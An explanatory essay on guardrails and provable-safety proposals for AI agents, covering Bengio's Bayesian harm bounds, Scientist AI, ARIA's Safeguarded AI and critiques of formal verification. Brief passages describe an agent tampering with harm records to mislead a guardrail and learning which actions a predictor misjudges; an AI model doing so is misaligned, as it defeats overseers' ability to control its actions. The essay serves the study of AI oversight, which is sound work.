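| Cutoff α | Theories kept | Highest chance of harm | Verdict at 1% tolerance | Verdict at 5% tolerance |
|---:|---|---:|---|---|
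| 0.5 | A | 0.1% | Allow | Allow |
| 0.1 | A, B | 2% | Block | Allow |
| 0.004 | A, B, C | 40% | Block | Block |

If each theory has a prior of at least 10% and the overseer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Only the last row meets that condition.

The guardrail blocks every action when one of the remaining theories predicts harm from all of them. Suppose C describes a hospital network so fragile that any action has a 40% chance of causing an outage. Two harmless actions would cut C's weight to about 0.37%, low enough for the guardrail to drop it at α = 0.004. But the guardrail won't let the agent take those actions, so the agent never gets the evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour; here, a technician could restart the server twice.

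### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a single hidden list of the same length determines the rewards for all the arms. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the hidden list both have a 1. The machine explodes if any single reward exceeds a limit, so the arms with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all start with the same weight.

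Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a cutoff near 0 made the guardrail reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With a cutoff near 1, the guardrail rejected very little and the agent often died. With cutoffs in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average. The game suited averaging because the hidden list was drawn at random according to the starting weights, and an overseer of a real agent can't count on such an accurate prior.

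For 95% confidence, the theorem requires a cutoff below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the cutoff is above 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee. With large cutoffs, the guardrail still overestimated the probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated that chance.

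The tolerance also applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths at a tolerance of 10%, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Scientist AI

No computer could weigh every theory of the world, so Yoshua Bengio wants to train a neural network to approximate the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a *Scientist AI*, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. The lack of goals matters because a guardrail with its own goals might approve harmful actions that served them.

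Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. A forum post calling a chemical harmless would become "this user wrote that the chemical is harmless", and the predictor would estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should teach it to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it gets no practice at steering events.

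The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm from an output with the chance if the system withholds it. If these are 3% and 1%, the difference in log-odds is

ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.1.

The system withholds the output if the difference exceeds a threshold. This measure is relative, so a rise from one in a million to three in a million also scores about 1.1. The prediction approximates the weighted average over theories, like the 0.86% in the server example. The 2024 theorem requires the highest plausible estimate, so it does not cover this prediction.

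The 2026 paper has a different theorem, about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many queries to cause a catastrophe, and few random patterns of error would do that. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward predictors for the consequences of their predictions.

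No one has measured either number, and the argument for C seems weaker. KataGo misjudged a whole class of looping groups, although nothing in its training rewarded that mistake. A predictor could likewise learn one misconception that makes it underestimate harm in thousands of related cases.

The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate from the available data, which is the predictor's own target, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. It excludes misuse, isolated honest mistakes, malicious instructions hidden in the input, and agents built on top of the predictor. The software that would rewrite the training text exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test them.

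LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. Its immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Money is no longer the main obstacle. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia in July. As of November 2026, however, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

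### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice, a programme with a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that releases only outputs with a mathematical safety guarantee. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped that successful demonstrations would help build agreement on deploying powerful AI only in this way.

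ARIA has since dropped most of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Existing projects continued, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

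Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, which states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from the cancelled training phase into an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. By December 2026, ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to the code in Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

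The new plan is much closer to ordinary software verification than to bounding everything an agent might do. Software is well suited to verification because its rules are written down and its specification doesn't have to describe most of society.

### What counts as harm

All these designs for open-ended agents need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the definition needs a detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this difficulty, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black-box model. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system finds ways to satisfy the measure without preventing harm.

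The definition also needs a baseline. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying without treatment and a 10% chance with it. A rule against any action with more than a 1% chance of death would forbid the treatment. Ammann's plan and the Scientist AI design both allow comparison with doing nothing. That comparison would permit the treatment, but it would also permit a careless treatment with a 29% chance of death, even if a better one were available.

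Data about harm can be misleading too. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues compared a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when someone *records* harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so a guardrail with a low enough cutoff keeps both. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory, under which nothing bad has happened. But the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful.

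For vague or disputed words, the same researchers propose keeping several interpretations of the specification and weighing them like other theories. This keeps the guardrail from committing to one wrong interpretation, but each added interpretation can lead it to block more actions. Evidence also can't settle every dispute. The Scientist AI paper claims accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and it doesn't promise convergence on moral truth. People who disagree about whether publishing an embarrassing fact is harmful still have to choose a rule.

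Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications can be written without mentioning harm. Engineers could try to prove that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a chip works only in one place and for a limited time. A designer can also use a *conservative specification*, which forbids more than necessary. For example, a system with no incentive to influence the outside world would be safe in many respects, but it couldn't do most of the work people want from agents. AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results, although automatic translation of rules into formal language is still prone to errors.

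These replies work best for narrow systems. For an agent with an email account and a general instruction to help, a list of forbidden outcomes can cover some serious harms, but it does not define harm.

### Wrong models and missing theories

Critics also object that any model of society will be wrong in ways nobody can list. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens as plans get longer. It also requires a trustworthy value of ε, which nobody has for the behaviour of a market or a crowd.

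Where probabilities are unavailable, the model can list a range of actions each person might take, and the verifier can require safety for all of them. Reachability analysis treats wind this way. But for an email, a range wide enough to be complete would usually include some harmful responses, so the verifier would reject the email.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. That seems right for the plan's steps, but much less so for its side effects. A company can reliably launch a product even if no one can predict how it will affect teenagers' sleep. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The overseer can then watch for observations that contradict the model, switch to a backup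 controller when they appear, and approve the system for only a short period at a time.

The same objection applies more strongly to the Bayesian theorem, which assumes that the exact truth is among the candidate theories. If it isn't, and the observations are independent draws from one source, the weight moves to the theories that predict the data best overall. Those theories can still omit a rare disaster, so the highest estimate in the set may be too low. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, like the short stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision.

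### A guardrail as capable as the agent

An agent may use facts that its overseer has never considered, and a predictor that lacks those facts can't predict the resulting harm. Does the guardrail then have to be as capable as the agent?

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker need not be as capable as the AI that found it. Ammann extends this idea to *certificates*, mathematical objects hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a quantity like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If the quantity never increases, the pendulum can never swing higher than its starting energy allows. The checker only has to confirm that the quantity never increases, however the AI found it. World models may also be simpler than the agents they constrain, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strong chess program.

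This answer doesn't carry over to a Bayesian estimate of harm, because the estimate comes with no certificate. To check that the highest plausible estimate is 2%, someone would have to know that no plausible theory gives a higher one, and finding such a theory is itself a hard search. The agent may also learn which actions the predictor misjudges, as KataGo's attackers did. Bengio proposes making the predictor highly capable too and relying on its lack of goals. If that works, the predictor may know as much as the agent, but the overseer has to trust the argument about the predictor's training instead of checking its answers.

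### Dickson's critique of formal verification

Andrew Dickson's criticism of these proposals concentrates on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

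Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For instance, researchers don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. This is a serious problem for the DNA service, whose world model has to connect a sequence with its effects on a body.

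An advocate of provable safety, replying under Dickson's post, accepts most of its specific points but draws a different conclusion. The advocate grants that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of difficulty, but argues that AI systems are becoming better mathematicians and that defenders will soon face much stronger adversaries. Better AI mathematicians make proofs easier to produce, but proofs about a cell or a city also require measurements that are missing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics couldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, and they propose inferring those facts from data with conservative allowances for uncertainty. This would give a bound on risk that is only as reliable as the data, rather than a proof from the laws of nature.

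Verified software is a better answer to Dickson because it needs no model of biology. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating system core, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a proof that the addition algorithm one neural network had learned adds all numbers correctly, a small success for the idea of rewriting networks as ordinary code. Addition is a toy example with an exact specification, and nobody has done anything comparable for a language model's judgement about whom to email.

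Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. If some developers restricted themselves to systems they could verify, others would build more capable ones without proofs. As a remedy, Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, similar to the ban on selling drugs without evidence of their risks.
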